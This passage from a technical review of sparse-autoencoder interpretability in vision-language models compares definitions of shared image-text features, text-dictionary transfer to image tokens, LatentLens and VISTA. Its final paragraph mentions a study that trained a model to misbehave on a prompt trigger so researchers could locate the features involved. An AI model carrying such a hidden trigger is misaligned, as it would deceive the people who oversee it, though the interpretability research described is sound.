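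Lou and colleagues' applications of the cosine weight don't show whether it picks out shared features. They scored training examples by the summed weights of their active features and fine-tuned LLaVA-NeXT-7B on the highest-scoring ones. Training on the top 20 per cent of examples gave 108 per cent of the benchmark score from the full dataset. But scoring examples by the number of features active on both image and text tokens gave 115 per cent at its best setting, which used half the data. In another test, they kept only the highest-scoring quarter of each image's patches and had the model classify the image. Accuracy stayed close to 70 per cent whether they scored patches with the cosine weight or with a count of active features that ignores text.

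The fourth definition requires the feature to have the same meaning on images and text. Most people would take "shared" to mean this, and it is the hardest definition to test, because someone has to interpret both sets of activations and judge whether their meanings match.

### One dictionary, four shares

A hypothetical dictionary of 1,000 features shows how much the definitions can differ. The test data has 900,000 image tokens and 100,000 text tokens, every feature has the same strength whenever it is active, and randomly paired image and text tokens have a cosine similarity of 0.30. Two averages are "comparable" if neither is more than four times the other, which corresponds to a modality score between 0.2 and 0.8.

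| Typical feature | Number of such features | Active on image tokens | Active on text tokens | Modality score | Cosine weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent on at least one kind of token | 380 | – | – | – | – |
| Commas, and a few stray patches | 410 | 0.001% | 4% | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Brick walls, and the word "although" | 120 | 1% | 1% | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Chairs, and the word "chairman" | 50 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.50 | 0.55 |
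| Buses, and the word "bus" | 40 | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.75 | 0.60 |

Under the first definition, all 620 features outside the top row (62 per cent) are shared. Requiring comparable activity removes the comma features and leaves 21 per cent. Requiring a cosine weight clearly above 0.30 leaves 9 per cent. Only the 40 features like the "bus" feature (4 per cent) mean the same thing on images and text.

Under the first definition, the share of features that respond to both images and text also depends on how much data the researcher looks at. The comma feature is active on 9 of the 900,000 image tokens. In a sample of 10,000 image tokens, it would have about a 10 per cent chance of being active on any of them. Around 370 of the 410 comma-like features would then seem to be text-only, and the share would drop from 62 to 25 per cent.

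In this example, each definition is stricter than the one before, but that isn't always so. A "bus" feature with five times as much activity on images as on text meets the fourth definition but not the second. Reporting all four results for each feature is therefore better than applying the definitions as successive filters.

### Comparing the labels

Lanza and colleagues' count is an automated version of the fourth definition. Of their 5,000 features, 249 had both an image label and a text label. They embedded the two labels with the text encoders of CLIP and ALIGN, another model trained to match images with text, and called the feature multimodal if the cosine similarity exceeded a threshold in both. They chose a threshold of 0.8 as a compromise:

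| Threshold | Multimodal features | Share of all 5,000 | Share of the 249 with two labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 223 | 4.5% | 90% |
| 0.8 | 132 | 2.6% | 53% |
| 0.9 | 23 | 0.5% | 9% |

Raising the similarity threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 cuts the count almost tenfold, so it isn't robust. The 90 per cent pass rate at 0.7 suggests that many pairs of short labels reach that similarity regardless of what they describe. Pairing each image label with the text label of a different feature would show how often this happens, and would give a better basis for choosing a threshold than a compromise between coverage and strictness.

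The labelling method probably also makes the two labels more alike, because the labelling model received both the image and its text each time. It was instructed to concentrate on the highlighted part, but if the same photograph is among the top examples for both labels, they are based partly on the same image and text.

The count also depends on the dataset. With the same model and dictionary, Lanza and colleagues found 19 multimodal features among the first 1,000 when they used LLaVA-NeXT's data, and 9 when they used a subset of COCO.

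In one of their published examples, the feature labelled "Breakfast food" is active on "eggs", "bacon" and "sausages", but also on "and", "like" and "using". It seems to respond to the topic of the passage as well as to particular words. Since an image accompanies the text, some of this activity may come from visual information that attention has copied to the text tokens. The feature would then be responding to the picture at both the image tokens and the text tokens. Running the same text without the image would rule this out, so a claim that a feature responds to both a picture and a word should come with a text-only run.

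### Human judgements at five depths

Rajaram and colleagues had people apply the fourth definition. The raters who judged the interpretability of features and neurons also described the image and text activations of each one separately. A feature or neuron counted as multimodal if the raters said its two descriptions matched.

This is a better test than comparing automated labels from the top five examples, because the raters also saw weak activations. But the same person wrote both descriptions and then compared them, and someone who has just described a feature's images as "boots" may look for boots in its text. Having different people write the two descriptions, and a third person match them among distractors, would avoid this.

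The shares of multimodal features and multimodal neurons both rose from layer 8 to layer 24. Far more neurons than features responded only to text. Rajaram and colleagues conclude that image and text representations are quite disjoint but increasingly shared in deeper layers. They plot the shares without stating them in the text, and the sample is too small for the exact values to matter much.

The sample size is also unclear. The appendix gives 25 features and 50 neurons from layers 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24, "for a total of 250 features". The total would be 375 if these numbers are per layer, or 75 if they cover all five layers together. A total of 250 would fit 25 features and 25 neurons per layer.

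In the two more favourable readings there are 25 features per layer. For a measured share of 50 per cent, the margin of error is then

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{25}} \approx 0.20$$

or about 20 percentage points either way. Layers 8 and 24 would have to differ by about 28 points for the difference between them to be convincing on its own. A steady increase across all five layers would have to total about 25 points. If the 25 features were spread over five layers, the margin for each layer would be around 44 points, and the trend in features would be close to worthless.

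The increase is still likely to be real, because it appears separately in neurons and in features. *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs* also finds better alignment in the middle and late layers. The early separation has some independent support too. When Rajaram and colleagues added directions derived from text at the image tokens, these changed the model's descriptions no more effectively than random directions did. But much of the increase in sharing comes after layer 12, where the image tokens hardly affect the output, so we may learn little from it about how the model arrives at its answers.

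### Overlap for ImageNet classes in LLaVA-1.5

Another approach is to compare the features that a concept activates in a picture and in words. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, trained a ReLU dictionary on activations from a middle layer of LLaVA-1.5 as the model captioned ImageNet photographs. They asked the model a question such as "What is a clock?" without any image and recorded the most active 1 per cent of features. Then they gave it a photograph of a clock, asked for a description without naming the object, and recorded the top 1 per cent again. The two sets overlapped considerably for nearly all the classes they examined.

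The text features in this comparison come from a text-only run. The image features are less convincing, because Olson and colleagues took them from the model's written response to the photograph and not from the image tokens. Both sets therefore come from text about clocks. The overlap shows that a picture and a question can lead the model to activate similar features while it writes, which is unsurprising if it recognises the object. The overlap isn't evidence that a clock's image tokens activate the same features as the word "clock".

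The overlap within a class should also be compared with the overlap between different classes. Two random sets, each containing 1 per cent of a dictionary's 32,768 features, would share only about three, but features for ordinary descriptive prose would be active in almost any response. If the photograph of a clock shares nearly as many top features with the definition of a shark as with the definition of a clock, most of the overlap has nothing to do with clocks. Olson and colleagues call the result qualitative and preliminary.

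### How one concept becomes two features

The dictionary can split a concept into an image feature and a text feature even when the model represents that concept similarly in images and text. A low share of features that respond to both therefore doesn't prove that the model represents images and text separately. *Same Concept, Different Directions* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) explains why ordinary training encourages this splitting.

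Suppose the model represents "bus" along the direction $\boldsymbol{\phi}$ in images and $\boldsymbol{\psi}$ in text. Both have length 1, and their cosine similarity is $\rho = \boldsymbol{\phi}\cdot\boldsymbol{\psi}$. A single feature for both does best by pointing halfway between them. It then captures a fraction $(1+\rho)/2$ of the squared length of each and misses the rest:

$$\text{share missed} = \frac{1-\rho}{2}$$

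If $\rho$ is 0.58, the halfway feature misses 21 per cent, while two separate features miss nothing. Splitting adds one entry to the dictionary but leaves L0 the same, because each token still needs only one active "bus" feature. Lee and colleagues prove that, when active features are very rare and the dictionary has at least two entries per concept, the best reconstruction gives every image direction and every text direction its own feature.

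If a dictionary has fewer entries than there are directions to represent, some directions have to share an entry. The dictionary then tends to merge directions at a small angle to each other, even if they stand for different concepts. A larger dictionary for the same model can therefore have a smaller proportion of features that respond to both images and text, and some of these shared features in a small dictionary may be spurious. Dead features don't count toward dictionary size here, so a large dictionary with many of them may behave like a small one.

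Lee and colleagues tested whether real models have such differences in direction by training separate dictionaries on the image and text embeddings of four models, including CLIP and SigLIP 2. They matched image features with text features by how strongly their activations correlated across COCO photographs and their captions. In CLIP, one pair of baseball features had a correlation of 0.67, but the cosine similarity of their directions was only 0.58. Even pairs with a correlation of at least 0.8 mostly pointed in clearly different directions.

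Part of that difference may come from training the dictionaries separately. Two dictionaries trained on the same data often contain different directions, as Paulo and Belrose showed for text models, so an image dictionary and a text dictionary would disagree somewhat even if the model used identical directions for both. Applying the same matching method to two dictionaries trained only on images would show how much disagreement to expect from training alone.

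Lee and colleagues then gave matched image and text features the same index, without changing their directions. In a retrieval test on COCO with CLIP embeddings, the correct caption came first for 16.0 per cent of images with the paired dictionaries and for 6.1 per cent with a single joint dictionary. Both approaches reconstructed the embeddings about equally well. The pairing procedure had an advantage because it used information about which caption belonged to which photograph, which ordinary joint training doesn't use. Still, the result shows that single-modality image and text features can have many correspondences that a count of shared features would miss.

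### The bridge score

Papadimitriou and colleagues found the same kind of split in joint dictionaries trained on CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP 2 and AIMv2 embeddings. Almost all of the frequently used features were active on only images or only text. To find pairs that might represent the same concept, they introduced the bridge score. For image feature $i$ and text feature $j$, it is

$$B_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\big[f_i(\mathbf{x}_{\text{image}})\,f_j(\mathbf{x}_{\text{text}})\big]\;(\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{d}_j)$$

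with the average taken over matching images and captions. The first factor is large if the features are active on the same pairs, and the second if their decoder directions are similar.

The bridge score tends to be higher for features that are active often. Suppose an image feature and a text feature for buses are active together on 1 per cent of pairs, with strengths of 2 and 3, and their directions have a cosine similarity of 0.58. Their score is 0.01 × 6 × 0.58 = 0.035. Now suppose an image feature is active on half of all images and an unrelated text feature is active on half of all captions, both at strength 1. They would be active together on a quarter of the pairs by chance. If their directions have a cosine similarity of 0.2, their score is 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05, which is higher than the bus pair's. Using correlation for the first factor, as Lee and colleagues do when they match features,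 would reduce the unrelated pair's score to zero.

A feature can look single-modality for reasons other than splitting. Papadimitriou and colleagues found that many features are active on only images or only text, even though their directions hardly distinguish the two. They attribute this to the sparsity rule. Suppose a feature scores 1.1 on captions about buses and 1.0 on photographs of buses, and the rule selects only features that score at least 1.05. The feature is then active only on text, although its two scores are almost the same. Researchers should check a feature's pre-sparsity scores on image tokens before calling it text-only.

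In their dictionary of 4,096 features, the 512 most used accounted for 99 per cent of the total activation. When they retrained with different seeds, matched features had an average similarity of 0.92 among these 512 but only 0.16 across the whole dictionary. The mix of images and text in the training data changed how many features of each kind appeared, but had little effect on the most used ones. A plain count of shared features therefore mostly counts rare features that another run might not reproduce. Weighting each feature by its total activation would give a more stable share, which researchers could report alongside the plain count.

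Both studies examine CLIP-type embeddings, not the activations inside a language model. CLIP's training explicitly pulls the vectors of matching images and captions together, whereas LLaVA's training only rewards correct text. The argument about splitting applies to any activations in which a concept has different directions for images and text. Finding out how different those directions are in LLaVA, and so how many concepts split, requires measuring LLaVA's own activations.

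To look for concepts split between an image feature and a text feature, one could record each feature's highest activation over a photograph's image tokens and, in a separate text-only run, its highest activation over the caption. One could then correlate each feature's image activations with every other feature's caption activations across many photographs. Pairs with a high correlation would be candidates for a split concept. Without the text-only run, information copied from the image tokens to the caption tokens could produce such correlations on its own.

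### Joint Sparse Autoencoders

If ordinary training splits concepts, changing the training can bring them together. Shu and Li, in *Sparse Circuits of Vision Language Alignment*, do this with a Joint Sparse Autoencoder, which breaks image and language activations down into one shared set of features. In LLaVA, they found highly correlated pairs of image and language units for concepts such as food and animals, and they describe similar structures in other vision-language models.

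Such a dictionary is convenient, because one index stands for a concept in both images and text. But finding shared features in it is weaker evidence that the model shares them, since the method looks for a shared description from the start. Lee and colleagues' analysis of a related method makes this precise. Dhimoïla and colleagues' aligned autoencoder adds a term to the loss that rewards features for being active on both an image and its caption. With a weight of $\lambda$ on this term, and a single concept with directions $\boldsymbol{\phi}$ and $\boldsymbol{\psi}$, merging the two into one feature lowers the total loss as soon as

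$$\lambda > \frac{2(1-\rho)}{1+\rho}$$

For the baseball pair, with $\rho = 0.58$, the limit is about 0.53. For two nearly unrelated directions with $\rho = 0.1$, it is about 1.64. Raising $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 2 would therefore change both pairs from split to shared, even though the model's activations haven't changed. These limits may not apply to the Joint Sparse Autoencoder, which may use a different loss, but any method that rewards alignment has to trade it off against reconstruction.

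The reward also doesn't distinguish between a shared concept and things that tend to occur together. Photographs of cows usually show grass, and their captions usually mention cows, so an alignment term could pair a feature for grass in images with one for the word "cow". Training choices unrelated to alignment can also lower the share of features that respond to both images and text. For instance, Liao and colleagues' penalties on scattered features more than doubled the share of image-only features at one layer.

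We would expect to find correlated pairs of features in LLaVA even if its language model handled images and text completely separately. Suppose we ran an image encoder and a text-only language model that had never been connected on matching photographs and captions, then paired up their features by correlation. We would almost certainly find a pair for buses, because buses are in both the photographs and the captions, even though the two models share nothing except the subject matter of their inputs.

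Several checks would make counts of shared features more informative when the training method imposes the sharing. Training the same autoencoder on photographs with shuffled captions would show how many shared features it produces when the pairs have nothing in common. Comparing its reconstruction error with that of an ordinary dictionary of the same size and L0 would show how much the alignment increases the error. If merging image and text features hardly increases it, their directions must have been close already. If the method gives each feature separate directions for images and text, papers should also report their cosine similarity, since two directions with the same index can be at right angles. Shu and Li also intervene on their pairs in both directions to test whether the model's output depends on them, which activation counts can't show.

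## Reading image tokens with a dictionary trained on text

The easiest way to interpret image tokens is to apply a text dictionary that others have already trained and labelled. Training a joint dictionary can push image and text features together, but a text dictionary is trained without images. If its "bus" feature is active on a photograph of a bus, the similarity between the image and text representations comes from the model rather than from the dictionary's training. The main risk is that image tokens contain information that text tokens don't, and that the dictionary has no features for it.

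### The precedent in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet's activations on text, then applied them to images. The feature for the Golden Gate Bridge was active on pictures of the bridge. Features for brain science, tourist attractions and transit infrastructure were also active on relevant images.

These examples show that features learned from text can respond to pictures, but they don't show how common this is, because the researchers chose the four features for being easy to interpret. The dictionaries explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the model's activations, but there is no separate figure for image tokens.

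Claude 3 Sonnet was also a favourable case because the dictionaries were trained on activations from the same model that received the images. For a LLaVA-type model, the available text dictionary was usually trained on the language model before visual instruction tuning.

### Public text dictionaries

*Gemma Scope* (2024), from Google DeepMind, provides more than 400 dictionaries for the Gemma 2 models, each trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens of text. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) extends the series to Gemma 3. *Llama Scope* provides dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B, and *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers every layer of seven Qwen models. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares these suites and adds one for the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models.

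| Suite | Language models | Training text | Vision-language model it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | SlimPajama | LLaVA-MORE |
| *Gemma Scope* | Gemma 2, 2B to 27B | proprietary | PaliGemma 2 |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | proprietary, plus chats | Gemma 3 itself |
| *Qwen-Scope* | Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 | proprietary | InternVL3.5-2B |

Gemma 3 is the most interesting of these because it is natively multimodal, with its developers training it on images and text together rather than attaching an encoder to a finished language model. Applying a Gemma Scope 2 dictionary to Gemma 3's image tokens would therefore repeat the Claude 3 Sonnet setup on an open model. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) uses the newer Gemma 4, but its dictionaries were trained only on image tokens, so they have no labels from text to reuse.

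Before using any of these suites, it helps to know which tokens the developers left out of training. According to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Gemma Scope, Gemma Scope 2 and Llama Scope exclude start, end and padding tokens. Qwen-Scope filters out very long vectors, without a published threshold. Filtering by length could matter for images, because the vectors for image and text tokens often differ in length. *The Unseen Bias* (2025) reports a substantial difference after the projector in every model it examines.

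The dictionary's FVU on image tokens is easier to interpret alongside its FVU on ordinary text. On Wikipedia articles, a Gemma Scope dictionary for layer 6 of Gemma 2 2B had an FVU of 0.23 with 38 active features per token and 0.19 with 76. An FVU of 0.25 on image tokens would therefore be good for this dictionary, although poor for many joint dictionaries.

### Three measures of alignment

In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues built a model so that a dictionary trained on text would fit it. They connected a CLIP encoder to the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and trained only a linear projector between them, on the usual 595,000 captions and then 665,000 instruction examples. Because the language model's weights stayed frozen, it could not develop new representations for images. The model performed about as well as the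 original 7-billion-parameter LLaVA, but clearly worse than LLaVA-1.5.

They then applied Gemma Scope at every layer and measured three things at the 256 image tokens:

- **Reconstruction error:** the raw squared error, not the FVU.
- **Sparsity:** L0 divided by the number of features in the dictionary.
- **Matching rate:** the share of images for which at least one of the three strongest features has a label that fits the image, according to GPT-4o.

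Before calculating the matching rate, they removed features active on more than 5 per cent of the images or more than 0.5 per cent of the text data used for labelling. Otherwise the top three would often be features that are active on almost anything. As a baseline, they took all three measurements on text-only runs, in which a written answer containing the relevant visual information replaced the image.

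All three measures converged around layer 18 of 26. From there on, the dictionary reconstructed the image tokens with low error and few active features, and the labels of the strongest features often matched the picture. In earlier layers, the error was high, many more features were active, and the labels rarely fit. The researchers conclude that image representations gradually approach the language model's own features and reach them in the middle to late layers.

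Longer vectors raise both the squared error and the number of active features. In the bus example, the "lettering" feature had a score of 0.05 before its bias of −0.1, so it stayed at zero. If the vector were ten times as long, the score would be 0.5 and the feature would have an activation of 0.4. Text-token vectors tend to grow as each layer adds to them, so part of the convergence at layer 18 may only reflect their lengths getting closer to those of image-token vectors. Reporting FVU for each kind of token, and repeating the measurement with all vectors rescaled to the same length, would settle this.

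The matching rate is more convincing, because making a vector longer hardly changes which features are strongest. But it needs a baseline for chance matches. Suppose a label from an unrelated image would fit 20 per cent of photographs, because many labels are vague. With three such labels, at least one would fit $1 - 0.8^3$, or 49 per cent, of photographs. Showing the judge each image with another image's labels would measure the actual chance rate. A constant chance rate wouldn't explain the steep rise in later layers, but it would make the absolute values much less impressive.

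### Base-model features on CIFAR-100

The frozen language model is unusual, since LLaVA-type models normally have a fine-tuned one. In an Alignment Forum post that they describe as work in progress, Chen, Gallifant and colleagues tested whether a text dictionary still works after this tuning. They took dictionaries of 16,384 features for the original Gemma 2B and applied them to a LLaVA model built on it, using photographs from CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of everyday things. For 100 photographs of dolphins, the most frequent of the retrieved features had these labels:

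| Layer | Label | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | "Technical information related to cooking recipes and server deployment" | 30 |
| 6 | "Phrases related to a specific book title: The Blue Zones" | 25 |
| 10 | "Terms related to underwater animals and marine research" | 88 |
| 12 | "Terms related to oceanic fauna and their habitats" | 77 |

The pattern was similar for skyscrapers, boys and clouds. Labels became relevant around layer 10, a little over halfway through the model. This is consistent with late alignment, and it shows that the original dictionary still has some use after fine-tuning.

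A label that is accurate for text can be misleading for images. At layer 12, a feature labeled as cloud computing was active on 89 of 100 photographs of clouds. The feature may be tied to the word "cloud" rather than to one of its meanings, like the chair feature that made a model write about a chairman.

Chen and colleagues also trained a linear classifier to predict the class from the active features. Its macro F1 (an average over classes, with a maximum of 1) nearly reached the 0.85 of the model's own image encoder. Features from layer 10 did better than those from layers 6 and 17. The classifier's score is weaker evidence for the text dictionary than it seems, because a classifier can use a feature that is consistently active on dolphins even if the feature's label is about cooking recipes. A dictionary of random directions would probably preserve much of the same information, so it would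 be the right baseline.

### The exception in Llama

In *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the three measurements with more models, using instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, each with three image encoders. Both Gemma models again aligned late. In Llama, the error and the number of active features stayed high at every layer, and the matching rate stayed low. They conclude that late alignment isn't universal and that Llama's representation space is harder for a projector to target.

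The Llama model could still use the images. With DINOv2 as the encoder, it answered 76.6 per cent of questions correctly on POPE, a benchmark that asks whether a given object is in an image. Guessing would score about 50 per cent, and the Gemma 2 2B model with the same encoder also scored 76.6 per cent. So image tokens can supply the information for an answer even if they never resemble text when read with the dictionary.

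The exception may be due as much to the projector as to Llama. The training recipe came from the earlier experiment with Gemma 2 2B. When Kravets and colleagues added a loss that kept the image tokens close to the text dictionary, the Llama model with DINOv2 rose from 76.6 to 84.2 per cent on POPE and from 41.0 to 51.6 per cent on GQA, another visual question-answering benchmark. Such large gains suggest the original projector was poorly trained. Applying Llama Scope to LLaVA-MORE would show whether the exception holds outside this recipe.

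### LatentLens

Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LATENTLENS*, interpret image tokens without a dictionary and reach a very different conclusion about the early layers. They run about 3 million short image descriptions through the language model and store the vectors of their words at eight layers. For each image token, they look up the stored vectors with the highest cosine similarity. For example, an image token on a church tower might be closest to the word "clocks" in a phrase about a stone tower with gold clocks.

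GPT-5 counted an image token as interpretable if at least one of the five nearest words was related to the picture. Across 15 models and all layers tested, 68 per cent of image tokens were interpretable. For two older methods, which compare image tokens only with the model's input word vectors or its output vocabulary, the figures were 32 and 24 per cent. In the nine models that the researchers built with frozen language models, including three based on Llama 3 8B, most image tokens were interpretable from the input onwards.

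Image tokens in the early layers were usually closest to text tokens from later layers. Even at the input, their nearest neighbours typically came from layers 8 to 16. The projector seems to produce something like the processed meaning of a word in context, rather than the raw word vector that the first layer normally receives.

This could explain why same-layer text dictionaries fail in early layers. A layer-2 text dictionary has features for what text tokens contain at layer 2. If image tokens at layer 2 look more like text tokens at layer 8, that dictionary will describe them badly even though their content is language-like.

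The 68 per cent figure may be too high. The stored phrases all describe everyday scenes, so words like "wall" or "sky" will fit many photographs by chance, and the judge also accepted words for things elsewhere in the image. In a test on three of the models, a thousandth of the stored vectors still gave 58 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the full set, so either the method is very robust or the test is easy to pass. The judge's verdicts agreed reasonably well with human ones (Cohen's κ of 0.68), but this doesn't measure how often words from a random image would pass.

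### Missing content or the wrong dictionary

An image token can have a correct nearest neighbour and still be reconstructed badly. If its cosine similarity with the vector for "clocks" is 0.3, that direction accounts for only $0.3^2$, or 9 per cent, of the token's squared length. "Clocks" can be the best match among millions and still leave the other 91 per cent unexplained. LatentLens is a test for some language-like content, whereas reconstruction error measures how much of the whole vector the text features fail to describe.

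In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) provide further evidence without using either method. They trained linear classifiers on the residual stream to identify which of 50 ImageNet classes a picture showed. In three LLaVA-type models, accuracy was poor in the early layers and rose sharply between the middle and late ones, while in Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL 7B it was high throughout. The limits of a text dictionary can't explain this difference, because the test didn't use one.

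The delay also affects how well the models answer factual questions. The researchers asked about things in photographs, such as which country a glacier is in, and counted only cases where the model had recognised the thing. LLaVA-MORE answered 23 per cent correctly, compared with 41 per cent for its original language model when given the name in text. Gemma 3 12B scored 40 per cent whether it was given the photograph or the name.

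In the text-only models, early MLPs process the name and help retrieve facts about it. The researchers copied these MLPs' outputs into the LLaVA-type models on questions that only the text-only model had answered correctly. This corrected 35 per cent of the answers on average, compared with 16 per cent when they inserted the outputs at random positions. In the LLaVA-type models, recognition apparently comes too late for the early MLPs to help retrieve facts.

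The evidence suggests that early image tokens in LLaVA-type models have language-like content, which a dictionary trained on text at the same layer mostly fails to show. But the content isn't yet in a form that the early layers can use like a word. It may also be less specific, since a token can resemble "ice" or "mountain" long before the model has identified a particular glacier.

Two experiments would test this explanation. The first would apply dictionaries from layers 8 to 16 to image tokens from layers 0 to 4, after rescaling the vectors to the length of text-token vectors. If fitting labels appear, the image tokens already contained the content and the same-layer dictionary failed to detect it. If none appear, but LatentLens still beats a baseline with shuffled images, the dictionary method is probably too insensitive. The second would apply Gemma Scope 2 to Gemma 3 12B. That model's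 classifiers did well from the early layers on, so if late recognition causes late alignment, its image tokens should match the text dictionary much earlier than those of LLaVA-type models.

### Training the projector to fit the dictionary

Kravets and colleagues also developed a method called VISTA that makes image tokens readable with a text dictionary by changing the projector. The image encoder, language model and dictionary all stay frozen. The projector learns from the usual loss for predicting the answer plus the text dictionary's reconstruction error on image tokens:

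$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}} + \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{l \in M}\|\mathbf{x}^{(l)} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}^{(l)}\|^2$$

Here $\mathbf{x}^{(l)}$ is the vector at an image token in layer $l$, $\hat{\mathbf{x}}^{(l)}$ is its reconstruction by that layer's text dictionary, and $M$ is the set of layers where the loss applies. The researchers used the first five layers. Applying the loss at every layer lowered the matching rate in the last layers and reduced accuracy more. Training took 200 to 290 GPU hours on A100 processors.

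They present VISTA as an alternative to adapting the text dictionary, which they think would take too much compute because training Gemma Scope took about a fifth as much as training GPT-3. But that figure covers more than 400 dictionaries trained from scratch, and Naghashyar and colleagues adapted their dictionary with only 31.6 million tokens.

With VISTA, image tokens matched text tokens in error and sparsity from the first layer, including in Llama. The loss rewards this, and the projector could achieve some of it just by making the vectors shorter. The matching rate is better evidence, because the loss contains no labels. With DINOv2 and Gemma 2 2B, the rate roughly tripled on average, to 0.63. It was still 0.58 on 500 pictures unlike the training photographs, including clip art, sketches and paintings.

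### Finding the object in the image

A feature's label can name an object in the image even when the feature is most active somewhere else. Kravets and colleagues took the three strongest features for each of 380 COCO photographs, kept those whose labels named a visible object, and checked whether the image token where the feature was most active lay inside the box around that object.

| Language model | DINOv2 | I-JEPA | CLIP |
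|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.927 | 0.702 | 0.201 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.918 | 0.717 | 0.642 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.913 | 0.770 | 0.261 |

I-JEPA, like DINOv2, learns from images without captions. The researchers attribute CLIP's low scores to its training on whole images, which does little to keep local details in the right patches. That can't be the full explanation, because CLIP scored 0.642 with Gemma 2 9B, so the encoder's output must still have contained information about location.

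The score also depends on object size. If the boxes cover a fifth of the image on average, choosing a token at random would score 0.2, about the same as CLIP with Gemma 2 2B. Since LLaVA normally uses a CLIP encoder, anyone who sees a "cat" feature active on one of its patches should check that the cat is in that patch.

### Removing and replacing objects

To test whether the text features work as labelled, the researchers changed them at the image tokens covering one object. They subtracted the text dictionary's "cat" direction to remove a cat, and added the "dog" direction to replace it with a dog. They made every edit at a strength of 10, in the first three layers of the Gemma models and the first two of Llama.

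The test used 100 COCO photographs in which the object covered 2 to 30 per cent of the image. A language model scored each new description 2 if the edit worked and added no false details, 1 if it worked but the description included invented details, and 0 if it failed. The comparison methods change features inside a CLIP encoder. VisionSAE is Pach and colleagues' method, and PatchSAE uses a dictionary trained on individual patches. All VISTA results in this table are for Gemma 2 2B.

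| Method | Encoder | Removal: 2 / 1 / 0 points | Mean | Replacement: 2 / 1 / 0 points | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisionSAE, whole image | CLIP | 11 / 84 / 5 | 1.06 | 8 / 49 / 43 | 0.65 |
| PatchSAE | CLIP | 5 / 55 / 40 | 0.65 | 34 / 31 / 35 | 0.99 |
| Same edits without VISTA training | DINOv2 | 10 / 2 / 88 | 0.22 | 3 / 0 / 97 | 0.06 |
| VISTA | DINOv2 | 47 / 49 / 4 | 1.43 | 59 / 28 / 13 | 1.46 |
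| VISTA | I-JEPA | 8 / 25 / 67 | 0.41 | 17 / 47 / 36 | 0.81 |
| VISTA | CLIP | 18 / 4 / 78 | 0.40 | 7 / 4 / 89 | 0.18 |

VISTA with DINOv2 achieved a mean score 35 per cent higher than the best comparison method for removal and 47 per cent higher for replacement. VisionSAE removed the object in 95 cases, compared with 96 for VISTA, but invented details much more often. Even with VISTA, the model invented details in about half of the successful removals. In one example, it described a person on the couch where the cat had been.

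The comparison also changes both the method and the encoder. With CLIP, VISTA did much worse than both comparison methods, so its lead depends on DINOv2. A fairer test would use the same encoder for every method.

The failure without VISTA training looks like strong evidence that text directions have no effect at ordinary early image tokens, which fits the finding of Rajaram and colleagues that such directions did no better than random ones. But the fixed strength of 10 may be partly responsible. If the image token vectors are much longer without VISTA training, adding a vector of the same size changes them proportionally less. Choosing the best strength separately for each model, or scaling it to the length of the image token vectors, would make this a proper control.

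### A different model

The effect on accuracy depends on the combination of language model and encoder. The GQA score fell from 43.5 to 42.1 with Gemma 2 2B and DINOv2, and from 49.6 to 44.2 with Gemma 2 9B and CLIP. With Llama, most scores improved for all three encoders.

The bigger drawback is that VISTA changes the model being studied. The new projector sends the language model different image tokens, and training pushes it to leave out whatever the text dictionary can't represent. Finding a "bus" feature in a VISTA model therefore doesn't show that the original model had one at the same place. VISTA makes sense for someone building a vision-language model who wants it to be easier to interpret. To study an existing model, one has to leave its projector unchanged and either accept the text dictionary's gaps in the early layers or use a dictionary trained on image tokens too. The public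 dictionaries in *MMDiff* for PaliGemma 2 and LLaVA-MORE are unlikely to help, because their training left image tokens out of the loss.

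## Comparing multimodal and text-only dictionaries of the same model

A text dictionary trained on the original language model can fit a vision-language model badly for two reasons. Multimodal training has changed the language model's weights, and images produce activations unlike those in the dictionary's training data. Researchers have to vary the model and the data separately to find out how much each contributes.

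### The four combinations

Two models and two kinds of data make four possible dictionaries:

| Language model | Text without images | Images and text |
|---|---|---|
| Before multimodal training | Gemma Scope, Llama Scope, Lou and colleagues (Mistral-7B) | – |
| After multimodal training | Lou and colleagues (LLaVA-NeXT-7B) | Lou and colleagues, Rajaram and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues |

Which dictionaries to compare depends on the question:

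- **Did multimodal training change how the language model represents text?** Compare the dictionaries trained without images, before and after.
- **What do images add?** Compare the text dictionary and the image-text dictionary of the model after multimodal training.
- **Did multimodal training change how the language model represents images?** Compare dictionaries trained on images and text, before and after.

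A text dictionary from the model before multimodal training and an image-text dictionary from the model after it differ in both model and training data, so the cause of any other difference between them is unclear.

The empty cell is hard to fill because a language model can't take images without a projector. However, the first stage of LLaVA's training produces a suitable model. It trains only the projector, so the result is the original language model with usable image tokens. The second stage changes the projector again, so a clean comparison would have to feed the same image tokens to both language models.

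The design comes from *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (2024), in which Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues used it on text models. They had trained a model to misbehave whenever a trigger appeared in its prompt, and wanted to find the features involved. They took the original model's dictionary of 256,000 features and trained it further in two orders, switching to the new data and then the new model, or the reverse. All the dictionaries start from the same one, so each feature keeps its position and researchers can compare its directions before and after each step.

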